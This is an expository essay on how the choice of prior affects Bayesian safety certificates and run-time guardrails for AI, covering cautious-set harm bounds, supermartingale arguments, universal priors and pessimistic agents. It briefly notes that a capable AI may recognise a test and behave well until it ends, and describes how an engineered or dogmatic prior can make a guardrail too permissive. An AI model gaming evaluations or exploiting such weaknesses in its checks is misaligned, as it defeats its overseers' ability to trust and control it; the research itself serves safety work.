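# Choosing the Prior in Bayesian Safety Certificates for AI

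## What a Bayesian safety certificate is and where the prior enters

A Bayesian safety certificate is a stated upper limit on the probability that an AI system will cause harm, together with the argument and assumptions behind that limit. It may cover a whole system before deployment or a single action when the system proposes it. Nobody knows exactly how the world works, so the Bayesian calculation uses many rival theories. Somebody has to give each theory a starting weight before looking at the data, and observations then raise or lower it. These starting weights are the prior. The final probability of harm depends on them, sometimes heavily, and researchers disagree about where they should come from.

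Such a limit is useful because passing tests is weak evidence of safety. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Yoshua Bengio points out that a failed test reveals a problem, but a system that passes may still be dangerous. Conditions in use may differ from those in the test, attackers may try things the testers never thought of, and a capable system may recognise the test and behave well until it is over. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while road conditions stay the same, and human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. Assessing safety in untested conditions requires a model of how the system and its surroundings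 work.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals that share three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in the world model's terms. The verifier is a procedure that determines whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, or how probable a violation is, and produces evidence that others can check. One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates molecular structures to disease, its specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and its verifier must show for each order that the risk stays below a conservative bound.

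An AI system follows a policy, a rule that turns past observations into a choice of action. The specification assigns each pair of a policy and a world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that somebody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates this value, and the system qualifies if the value falls within a permitted range. The certificate is therefore a statement about the model, and it applies to the real world only as far as the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001 and n is 300, this lower bound is about 74 per cent.

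The same paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 and attributes strong guarantees only to the top three levels. Those levels require at least a known bound on how far the result of a finite calculation can be from the final answer. World models have a separate scale from 0 to 5, where a distribution over theories that a machine has learned from data is at level 2, or at level 4 if it passes additional checks. The two scales are independent, so a strict verifier and an impressive proof do not make up for a poor world model.

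A Bayesian safety certificate uses a distribution over theories instead of the single best theory mainly because learned models tend to be confidently wrong in situations unlike their training data. *When World Models Lie* (2026), a study of robots and other systems that check their safety against a learned model, finds that errors in the model make the safety check either needlessly restrictive or, worse, overconfident in regions that are in fact unsafe. A check based on one theory leaves out any other theory that fits the data equally well and predicts disaster. With a distribution, the harm figure is firm where the theories agree about an action and reflects their disagreement where they don't. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on this to answer the complaint that the world is too complicated to model. They reply that the uncertainty goes into the model and the guarantee becomes correspondingly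 weaker. They add that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is fair, though a long list of probabilities over theories can be explicit and still be hard to judge.

A distribution over theories can also be used at run time in a guardrail, a check that blocks an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that would explain the observations and weighs them. A second component uses the weighted theories to assign probabilities to answers to questions, such as whether a proposed output would do unacceptable harm.

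### Bayes' rule

In what follows a theory is one complete hypothesis about how the world produces observations and harm. Three quantities attach to each theory T. The prior, P(T), is the probability that T has before the data are in. The likelihood, P(D | T), is the probability that T gave to the data D that actually turned up. The posterior, P(T | D), is the probability of T once the data have had their effect. Bayes' rule connects them:

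P(T | D) = P(T) × P(D | T) / [sum of P(T′) × P(D | T′) over all theories T′]

The denominator only rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two theories, the rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds after the data equal the odds before the data multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods. The odds therefore shift toward the theory under which the actual observations were more probable. If the observations were equally probable under both theories, the odds stay the same, however much data there is. A theory with a prior of zero always has a posterior of zero, which is why so many of the theorems in the field assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is among those under consideration and has a prior above zero.

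The rule leaves the choice of prior open. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates it with ravens. The rules of probability do not require someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black, to become more confident that the next one will be black, although most people would say they should. Their confidence goes up under some consistent priors and down under others. Subjective Bayesians accept every consistent prior. Objective Bayesians want a further rule that keeps bias out, and often propose spreading probability evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise, a principle that has long been controversial. Leaving this disagreement unresolved may be acceptable for an individual's beliefs, but a safety certificate has to persuade people who did not choose the prior.

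### Two ways to get a risk figure

The posterior can be used to calculate a probability of harm in two ways. One is to average the probabilities of harm under all the theories, weighting each by the theory's posterior probability. The other is to take the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a committee to explain the difference between averaging predictions and taking the most pessimistic one. The committee's members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data, and one unknown member is right. Averaging amounts to a vote with equal weights. This works well if the majority happens to agree with the member who is right, but if only that member foresees harm, the others outvote the warning. Taking the most pessimistic prediction avoids this, since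 the true risk can never be higher than the highest prediction. The drawback is that one eccentric member could block everything, so the method needs a rule for deciding who is on the committee.

Their rule ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. These theories make up the cautious set, and the worst of them determines the harm bound. A smaller α lets in more theories, which gives a more cautious bound. If α is small enough relative to the prior of the true theory, the bound holds with a probability that one can state in advance.

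### An example with two theories

Suppose there are only two theories to consider. Each action has a 0.0001 chance of causing harm according to theory A, and a 0.01 chance according to theory B. The system has taken 300 actions without causing harm. The guardrail permits the next action if its estimated probability of harm is at most 0.001.

Under theory A, the probability of 300 harmless actions in a row is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 0.970. Under theory B it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. The clean record therefore divides the odds on B by roughly 20, but the final odds also depend on the prior. With a prior of 0.5 on B, the odds begin at 1 to 1 and end near 1 to 20, so the posterior on B is about 0.048. The averaged risk is then 0.952 × 0.0001 + 0.048 × 0.01, or about 0.0006. The table repeats the calculation for two other priors and adds the worst-theory figure, with α set at 0.01.

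| Prior on B | Posterior on B | Averaged risk | Worst theory in the cautious set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.0006 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

An assessor who averages will allow the action with a prior of 0.01 or 0.5 on B and block it with a prior of 0.9. The verdict changes at a prior of about 0.66, and the record of 300 actions gives the assessor no basis for choosing a starting prior above or below that value.

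The worst-theory figure, by contrast, changes in a single jump as the prior varies. It is 0.01 while theory B is in the cautious set and 0.0001 once B drops out. With α at 0.01, the jump comes at a prior on B of about 0.17, so an assessor who starts from even odds blocks an action that averaging would allow. With α at 0.1, the same assessor drops B and allows the action. The certificate still depends on the prior, which now helps determine which theories are in the cautious set, and it also depends on α, which somebody has to choose.

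Both figures are calculated correctly. Each average is the right probability of harm for someone who really holds the prior used to compute it, but it is not an upper limit on the risk under the true theory. If B is true, the assessor who started from even odds and reported 0.0006 understated the risk by a factor of about 17.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, reaches a similar difficulty from engineering. He imagines a program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin, and that passes every test. The prior probability that the whole table is correct is unknown and may be extremely small, and Worden concludes that no finite number of successful tests will bring the posterior near 1. This conclusion is too strong for any particular prior above zero, since a tester could in principle check every entry in a finite table. But Worden is right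 that an unknown prior is a problem, because nobody can say how many tests would be enough until someone states the prior.

### Who should fix the prior, and who could check it?

The three assessors in the table have the same data and the same two theories, and a proof-checker would find no mistake in any of their arithmetic. An outsider deciding whether to rely on the certificate therefore has to examine the prior itself. That leaves open who or what should set the prior, and how someone who had no part in the choice could check it.

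The literature on guaranteed safety has long recognised that trust in a certificate rests on its assumptions. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British government research programme, calls the mathematical models the "root of trust" for certification and requires teams of humans to audit them. The programme has since moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for formal modelling and proof, and now considers timely international agreement on checking powerful AI in this way less likely. It still places trust in the assumptions, however. Ammann writes in the May 2026 edition that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people therefore have to understand and audit with care. Dalrymple and colleagues point to other dangerous industries, where developers must set out every premise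 behind their risk figures so that a regulator can challenge it. A prior is such a premise, but it is hard to challenge because a regulator cannot measure whether theory B deserved 0.5 or 0.9 in the way an inspector can measure the thickness of a pressure vessel.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a more recent version of Scientist AI, in which a predictor is trained to approximate the posterior that follows from a given prior and a fixed body of data. Their safety theorem measures danger by that posterior rather than by the unknown truth, so the guarantee can depend heavily on the prior. They acknowledge that a bad prior can make the posterior mistaken, and that someone could engineer the prior, or the way the data are collected, to steer the system towards harmful outcomes. The theorem excludes neither possibility,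 and it assumes that whoever builds the system chose the prior for accuracy alone.

Five views of how to choose the prior, or what to put in its place, have serious support. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues rely on breadth: the prior should give weight to so many theories that the true one is sure to be among them, and the harm bound should then come from the worst theory in the cautious set. Advocates of simplicity give more weight to theories with shorter descriptions, because they want a general rule to replace anyone's judgement. Robust Bayesian analysis requires the certificate to hold for even the least favourable prior in a stated set. Supporters of credal sets go further and treat belief itself as a set of probability distributions, arguing that the evidence often does not justify one exact number. In the most conventional view, the developer should declare and justify one prior, then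 repeat the calculation with others to see whether the verdict changes.

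## The view that a broad prior and a cautious theory suffice

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues require little of the prior beyond giving the true theory some weight. They design the rest of the method to work without anyone knowing which theory is true. It relies on the most pessimistic theory among those that still have enough posterior probability.

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio wants the set of theories to include computer programs of any length, with a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ for a program that takes L bits to write down. Since programs can express any computable hypothesis, he is confident that the set contains a correct explanation, or at least the best one a human could conceive. He also expects established human theories to have a fairly high prior, because a program can identify a published theory by quoting its reference, which takes few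 bits, but has to spell out a new one in full. The AI should therefore foresee any harm that a person could foresee by using a human theory that fits the data.

Bengio favors a broad prior because he thinks omitting a true theory is a much more serious mistake than including a false one. If the prior includes a false theory that predicts disaster, the system rejects some harmless actions. If it omits the only theory that predicts a real disaster, the system can be confidently wrong.

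All the theorems assume a Bayesian oracle, a source of exact posteriors and of exact harm probabilities under each theory. Matt MacDermott, who co-wrote the paper, agrees that obtaining such an oracle is the hard part, and describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. The theorems are still useful because they show what the prior must provide even when every calculation is exact.

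### Independent data

The simplest case is independent, identically distributed data, where every observation comes from the same source and none affects the others. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues assume a countable set of theories (one that can be written as a list, even an endless one), in which no two theories make identical predictions and the true theory, T*, has a prior above zero. Under these conditions, the posterior of T* tends to 1 as observations accumulate, so after some number N of observations it stays higher than that of any other theory.

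Each observation changes the logarithm of the odds on the true theory against a rival. The average change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the rival's predictions are from the true ones and is positive whenever they differ. In the earlier example, theories A and B put the chance of harm per action at 0.0001 and 0.01. If B is true, the log odds on B against A rise by an average of about 0.036 per action, so the odds grow roughly tenfold every 64 actions.

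For an infinite list of theories, the proof uses Doob's 1949 theorem. The theorem guarantees convergence for every true theory outside a set whose total prior is zero, and a theory with a prior above zero cannot belong to that set. The argument fails for a continuous range of theories, such as all accident rates between 0 and 1, because a smooth prior gives each exact value a probability of zero.

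To obtain a harm bound, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, written h(T), and selects the theory with the largest product. Call this cautious theory C. Once there have been N observations,

P(T* | D) × h(C) ≥ P(C | D) × h(C) ≥ P(T* | D) × h(T*)

The left-hand inequality holds because T* has the highest posterior, and the right-hand one holds because C has the largest product. Dividing both ends by P(T* | D) gives h(C) ≥ h(T*), so the harm probability under the cautious theory is at least as high as the true harm probability.

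Any prior above zero works in the long run, but the prior affects N, and the theorem gives the operator no way to check whether N has passed. Suppose B is true and the prior odds are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 against it, the odds that a 1,000-bit difference in program length gives under Bengio's weighting. If evidence for B accumulates at 0.036 nats per action, the guardrail selects theory A and reports a risk of 0.0001 for about the first 19,000 actions, some 190 of which would cause harm. Anyone watching would have stopped the system long before then, but the theorem does not cover that period.

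### When actions shape the data

An AI system that acts in the world does not receive independent data, because its choices affect what it observes next and conditions change. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues therefore let each theory be a probability distribution over entire sequences of observations. They also allow different theories to make the same predictions. Two theories that always predict the same observations keep the same relative weights forever, so convergence to the true theory is not guaranteed. The weaker general result is that the posterior of the true theory is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior.

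The proof follows the inverse of that posterior, W = 1 / P(T* | D), which rises when the true theory loses ground. Let z be a possible next observation. Its probability under T*, given everything observed so far, is p(z). Its average probability under all the theories, weighted by their current posteriors, is m(z). By Bayes' rule, observing z has this effect:

new W = old W × m(z) / p(z)

The true theory loses ground when the actual observation was more probable on average than it was under T*. To find the expected new value of W, multiply each possible value by its probability p(z) and add up the results. The p(z) cancels:

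expected new W = sum of [p(z) × old W × m(z) / p(z)] = old W × sum of m(z) ≤ old W

The sum covers the observations possible under T*. It cannot exceed 1, because the m(z) are probabilities, and it is less than 1 if another theory allows observations that T* rules out. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its current value.

A small example shows the cancellation. The true theory has a prior of 0.01, so W starts at 100, and its only rival has a prior of 0.99. The probability that an alarm sounds on the first day is 0.05 under the true theory and 1 under the rival. If the alarm sounds, the posterior of the true theory falls to about 0.0005 and W rises to 1,981. If the alarm stays silent, this rules out the rival and W falls to 1. Under the true theory, the expected value of W after the first day is therefore 0.05 × 1,981 + 0.95 × 1 = 100,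 the same as its starting value.

A supermartingale can still rise by bad luck, as W does when the alarm sounds. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues explain this bound by treating W as the price of a share. Suppose you buy the share at the start and sell it if the price ever reaches ten times what you paid. If the chance of that were more than one in ten, you would make a profit on average, which is impossible with a share whose price is never expected to rise.

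W starts at 1 / P(T*). Let the level be 1 / (δ × P(T*)), where δ is a small probability of failure that the operator chooses. The starting value divided by the level is δ, so W reaches the level with probability at most δ. In terms of the posterior itself, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(T* | D) > δ × P(T*) at every point in time

Because this result covers all times at once, operators can look at the data as often as they like, and stop whenever they like, without weakening it. It is also about as strong as it can be. In the alarm example, with δ at 0.05, the lower bound on the posterior is 0.0005. With probability 0.05, the alarm sounds and the posterior falls to 0.000505, just above the bound. If the two theories agree about everything after the first day, the posterior stays there permanently.

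### From the floor to a harm bound

The quickest way to get a harm bound is to divide by the floor. The true probability of harm equals P(T* | D) × h(T*) divided by P(T* | D). The numerator is no larger than the largest such product for any theory, and the denominator is above δ × P(T*). This gives

h(T*) ≤ [largest value of P(T | D) × h(T)] / [δ × P(T*)]

The denominator is so small that, with 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ at 0.05, dividing by it multiplies the numerator by 20,480. A single theory with a posterior of 0.001 and a harm probability of 0.1 then pushes the bound above 1, which makes it useless because no probability exceeds 1.

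The cautious set avoids the division. If its cut-off α is below δ × P(T*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of T* stays above α forever. The ranking rule requires only that a theory's posterior be at least α times a combined posterior that is never more than 1, so T* always stays in the set. The highest harm probability in the set is then at least the true one.

This bound holds for all actions simultaneously, so an agent gains nothing by searching for actions that merely look safe, provided the calculation is exact. The set is finite even if there are infinitely many theories, because each further member multiplies the combined posterior by at least 1 / (1 − α) and the total cannot exceed 1. However, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect the set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior.

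The overall bound on harm depends on δ as well as on the guardrail threshold. If the true theory drops out of the set, which can happen with probability δ, there is no bound on harm. With a guardrail threshold of 0.001 and δ at 0.05, the best guarantee available is that the guardrail will allow a proposed action and the action will do harm with probability at most 0.051. An overall bound near 0.001 requires a δ of that order too, and α has to shrink in proportion.

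The method grew out of earlier work on cautious agents. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) constructs an idealised pessimistic agent that avoids unprecedented events with a probability as high as its designers like, without being given a definition of a bad event. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced the ranking rule with α for an AI that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any theory in the set gives to the demonstrator choosing it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

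### The cut-off depends on an unknown prior

The operator can choose δ, but the condition α < δ × P(T*) also depends on the prior of the true theory, which nobody has identified. This causes no difficulty when there are 1,024 equally weighted theories, the number in the simulation that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues ran. The true theory then has a prior of 1/1,024, so if δ is 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005.

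Weighting programs by length makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, or about 125 characters of plain text. Its prior is then around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and α must be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. Nobody knows how long the true theory is, so the operator has to assume a maximum length. If the true theory is longer than that, the guarantee weakens without any outward sign. The theorem guarantees that the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α / P(T*), so it guarantees nothing once α reaches P(T*).

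Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true theory. Developers will have to estimate that prior, and Cohen and colleagues admit that they have no general guidance on how to do so. They also think that weighting programs by length does not solve the problem of the priors.

A very small α can still be practical if there are few theories and the data soon separate them. In a toy example from the same paper, an AI imitates a human employee of a travel agency, choosing restaurants for three fussy clients. It considers about half a million theories of how the employee chooses, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the AI asked the employee for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. If the theories had equal priors, the chance of the true one ever being dropped was at most about five in a billion.

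The general theorem is far less encouraging than the toy example. It bounds the sum, over all time, of the cubed probabilities of asking for help, and this bound grows roughly with the fourth power of 1 / P(T*). For 1,024 equally weighted theories and an α of 0.00005, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for each available action. Requests for help eventually become rarer, but a bound this large has no practical value.

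Cohen and colleagues suggest improving the prior by letting the AI watch the demonstrator for a while, then using the resulting posterior as the prior in the theorem. This works well if many rival theories make wrong predictions early on. When half the weight is on theories that confidently predict the wrong action, a single observation nearly doubles the posterior probability of the true theory. But the early data hardly help if each rival's predictions differ from the true theory's only later, as with a theory that predicts an ordinary world until some future disaster.

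Giving every theory the same prior would make P(T*) known, but this works only if the set of theories is fairly small, because equal weights on a truly broad set prevent learning. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider every function that assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs. If all these functions start with the same weight, observing the outputs for some inputs leaves all k outputs equally probable for every other input. For example, if the inputs are situations and the two outputs are harm and no harm, the probability of harm in a new situation is still one half after a thousand harmless outcomes. Past experience cannot justify a better prior either, because learning from past problems which functions to expect is a learning problem of the same form. A broad prior is therefore useful only if it favours some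 theories over others, and the data cannot determine which.

### Judging each theory against its own prior

The cautious set applies a single cut-off to theories that may start with very different priors. The supermartingale argument also supports a test that avoids this. Multiplying W by the constant P(T*) gives P(T*) / P(T* | D), the ratio of the true theory's prior to its posterior. This ratio is still a supermartingale, and it starts at 1 whatever the prior was. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

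The operator can therefore keep every theory whose posterior is at least δ times its own prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains the true theory at all times, and the operator needs to know only that P(T*) is above zero. The highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is again an upper bound on the true harm probability.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, developed this prior-posterior ratio for statistical estimation. In one example, they draw from an urn of 650 green and 350 red balls, and after 61 draws they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that most of the balls are green. The range of estimates is narrowest when the prior is concentrated near the truth, and wider but still valid when the prior puts almost no weight there. They recommend a uniform prior to people who have no idea where the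 truth lies.

A poor prior does so little damage because, by Bayes' rule,

P(T | D) / P(T) = P(D | T) / [average of P(D | T′) over all theories T′, weighted by the prior]

The theory's own prior cancels on the right-hand side, so the test compares the probability of the data under the theory with their average probability. The prior affects only that average. The table applies the test to theory B from the earlier example, with δ = 0.05.

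| Prior on B | Posterior divided by prior after 300 harmless actions | Harmless actions in a row before B leaves the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.051 | 303 |
| 0.5 | 0.096 | 369 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 528 |

After 300 harmless actions, B is in the set under all three priors, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.001 blocks the next action in each case. Under the ranking rule with α at 0.01, the assessor whose prior on B was 0.01 had already dropped B. The prior still affects how long a clean record the system needs, but the difference between 303 and 528 actions is modest for priors so far apart.

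If the prior covers all programs, the guardrail blocks every action. Consider a program that lists the 300 observations so far and then predicts disaster whatever the AI does next. The data have probability 1 under this program, and their average probability under the prior cannot be higher than that. The program's posterior is therefore at least as high as its prior, so it passes the test for any δ. If the next action does no harm, this program is refuted, but another one lists 301 observations and predicts disaster after those. A prior over all programs includes such a program for every possible record, so the harm bound is always 1.

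Ebtekar and colleagues give a reason to disregard such programs. They call a predictor inaccessible if it contains data nobody has yet seen, since nobody could have written it in advance, and we should not worry that our own predictions are worse. But anyone who accepts this reason has to give some theories less weight on grounds other than their fit to the data. The prior-posterior test does not allow this, because each theory's own prior cancels out.

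The ranking rule takes the prior into account, so a program that lists a long record ranks lower because of its length. But a shorter rival can copy the true theory and add one exception, for instance that every action after a certain date causes a catastrophe. If the exception takes k extra bits, the copy has about 2⁻ᵏ times the prior of the original. The two make the same predictions until that date, so the ratio of their posteriors doesn't change before then. Once the true theory has most of the posterior, an α of 5 × 10⁻³⁰³ keeps every copy whose exception takes up to about 1,000 bits. Raising α to 0.00005 would reduce the limit to about 14 bits, but the guarantee would no longer cover a true theory 1,000 bits long.

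Bengio, Cohen and colleagues recognise this difficulty in their first open problem, which is that simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. If its assumptions hold, their theorem protects against underestimating harm, but it does not limit how far the bound can overestimate it.

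### How PAC-Bayes bounds treat the prior

Another branch of learning theory allows a poor prior, but gives a weaker guarantee as a result. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limit how much worse a predictor will do on new data than on its training data. The user fixes a prior P over predictors before seeing the data, and can then choose any distribution Q over the same predictors, by any method. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) stresses that the prior is a device for the analysis. The learning algorithm need not use it, and Q need not come from Bayes' rule.

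*Bound to Disagree* (2026) gives a standard version. For n independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all choices of Q at once,

average true loss ≤ average observed loss + √{ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / δ)] / 2n }

The averages are over predictors drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from the prior P. If Q puts all its weight on one predictor, this term is the negative logarithm of that predictor's prior probability.

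Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the prior, the penalty grows slowly as the prior shrinks. With 10,000 examples and δ at 0.05, the bound adds 0.028 to the observed loss for a predictor that was one of 1,024 with equal priors, and 0.19 for a predictor with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The penalty grows less than sevenfold between these two cases, whereas the cut-off α had to shrink by a factor of about 10²⁹⁸. If the observed loss is zero, sharper versions of the bound add an amount roughly proportional to KL(Q‖P) / n. Even then, certifying a harm rate of 0.001 for the predictor with the smaller prior would take something like 700,000 harmless examples.

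PAC-Bayes bounds do not require the true theory to be in the set, and the same mathematical tools can extend them to data that are not independent. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, combine supermartingales with Ville's inequality to obtain versions that hold at all times simultaneously. However, these bounds limit an average. With independent data, it is the average loss over new cases from the same source, so a predictor can have an excellent bound and still miss the one situation in which an action would be disastrous. When conditions change, the average in Chugg and colleagues covers the steps already taken. A PAC-Bayes bound does not give the probability of harm from the next action, which a guardrail needs.

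## The view that simplicity should set the prior

A broad prior has to favour some theories over others, and advocates of simplicity give higher priors to theories with shorter descriptions. Bengio's weight of 2⁻ᴸ for a program of L bits follows this rule. The original version is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The weight 2⁻ᴸ is the chance of producing a particular L-bit program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the prior. Every program has to mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight at or below 1.

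The case for this prior is strong. Any theory whose predictions a computer can calculate has a program and therefore a prior above zero, so realizability fails only if the world is uncomputable. Nobody has to choose which theories to include. The universal prior also allows learning from data, which equal weights on a broad set of theories do not, and a short argument shows how fast that learning is.

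If the true theory is a program of L bits that predicts every observation with certainty, the universal prior gives the whole sequence of observations a probability of at least 2⁻ᴸ, because the true program alone contributes that much. The averaged prediction makes an error when it gives the actual next observation a probability of one half or less. Each error at least halves the probability of the sequence so far. Since that probability never falls below 2⁻ᴸ, there can be at most L errors, however long the system runs.

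A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and someone has to choose that language. The usual answer to this worry is the invariance theorem. If an interpreter for language X can be written in language Y using c bits, then every program in X also runs in Y with c extra bits, so every program's weight in Y is at least 2⁻ᶜ times its weight in X. As Leike and Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), switching languages changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant.

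### How large the constant can be

A constant difference in program length is negligible over an infinite run, but a certificate has to rest on the data available when someone needs it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) lists the lengths of programs that competitors wrote, in as few bytes as possible, for Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule that decides which cells on a grid live and die. The lengths are 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. The gap between 6 and 96 bytes is 720 bits, so the choice of language can change the prior of the same rule by a factor of 2⁷²⁰, which is more than 10²¹⁶.

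Theories A and B from the earlier example have harm rates of 0.0001 and 0.01 per action, so each harmless action multiplies the odds on A by about 1.01. If a change of language moves the prior odds by 720 bits towards B, the system must take about 50,000 harmless actions in a row to undo the change. The invariance theorem holds here, but it doesn't help an assessor who has to decide after 300 actions.

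The choice of language can involve a lot of judgement, as Bengio's own proposal shows. A program can cite a human theory briefly only if the language includes a library of such theories. Citing one theory from a library of a million takes about 20 bits, while writing it out in full might take thousands. Including human knowledge seems sensible, but whoever decides what goes into the library sets a large part of the prior.

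### Badly chosen universal machines

Pure prediction is the favourable case for a simplicity prior, because the data don't depend on what the predictor expects, whereas an agent's data depend on its actions. AIXI, an idealised agent introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000, takes the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior. Leike and Hutter proved that there can be no general invariance theorem for AIXI by constructing universal machines (computers that can run any program) whose priors make AIXI misbehave.

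The dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however bad. It puts most of the weight on a zero-reward world, which behaves like the ordinary mixture of all computable worlds while the agent follows the chosen policy but pays zero reward forever after any departure. If the ordinary mixture has ε times the weight of the zero-reward world, the zero-reward world has a posterior of 1 / (1 + ε). This stays constant while the agent obeys, because both make the same predictions. With ε at 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to permanent zero reward. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a departure is worth less than 0.01 in expectation, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from obeying.

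Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Their machine treats the first m bits of each program as a key and uses it to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the simulated world. All keys have the same weight, so every sequence of actions has the same expected result and the agent has no reason to prefer one. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" under which a computable version of AIXI takes no actions.

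These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say we should regard them as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive one from a stable distribution over universal machines, based on how easily they simulate each other, and found that no such distribution exists. Accepting only machines with short interpreters to and from some reference machine leaves open which reference machine to choose, and it doesn't exclude every dogmatic machine. With ε at 0.01, ordinary programs need only seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine. In the other direction, the interpreter has to contain the dogma, which rules out complicated dogmas but not simple ones such as "do nothing".

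The same trick could make a guardrail too permissive. A machine might put nearly all the weight on worlds in which one untried action is harmless, and no record of other actions would reduce that weight. A guardrail that averages over worlds would then allow the action the first time an agent proposed it.

Exploration corrects a dogmatic prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent samples a theory from its posterior and acts on it for a while. But exploration is a poor remedy when safety matters. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, an agent with a guarantee of this kind, has to take exploratory actions that it already considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

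### Pessimism under a universal prior

If an agent cannot safely test its prior by exploring, it can treat unfamiliar events as dangerous and leave them to somebody else. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* does this using theories that match the true one with one exception. Such theories kept the harm bound high in the previous section, but here they provide the protection.

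The agent ranks its theories by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then looks for the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these theories. If that plan's worst-case expected reward is zero, the agent defers to a mentor, who may be a person. It may also defer if the mentor would earn much more reward under a theory of the world and a theory of the mentor, both sampled from the posterior.

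Now let E be an event that has never happened, such as some kind of accident that the designers never thought of. Among the theories is a copy of the true one in which all rewards are zero once E happens. The data cannot separate the copy from the original before E happens. As long as the copy remains in the set, any action that brings about E is worth zero in the worst case, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's theorem says that

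probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) / P(copy)

where P(copy) is the copy's prior. The designers don't have to describe E, though the set of theories has to include the copy.

A prior based on length makes P(copy) tiny. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits and the exception another 50, P(copy) is about 2⁻¹⁰⁵⁰. Keeping the failure probability below 0.05 then requires leaving out no more than about 4 × 10⁻³¹⁸ of the posterior, which is much the same difficulty as setting α. A long initial period of watching the mentor can again raise the weight of the true theory, but the copy remains 2⁵⁰ times less probable than the true theory.

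### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar guarantee without a worst-case calculation. Their agent maximises ordinary expected reward under a universal prior. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows for a reward of −L, for some large L that the designers choose. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it can tell, could lose an enormous amount.

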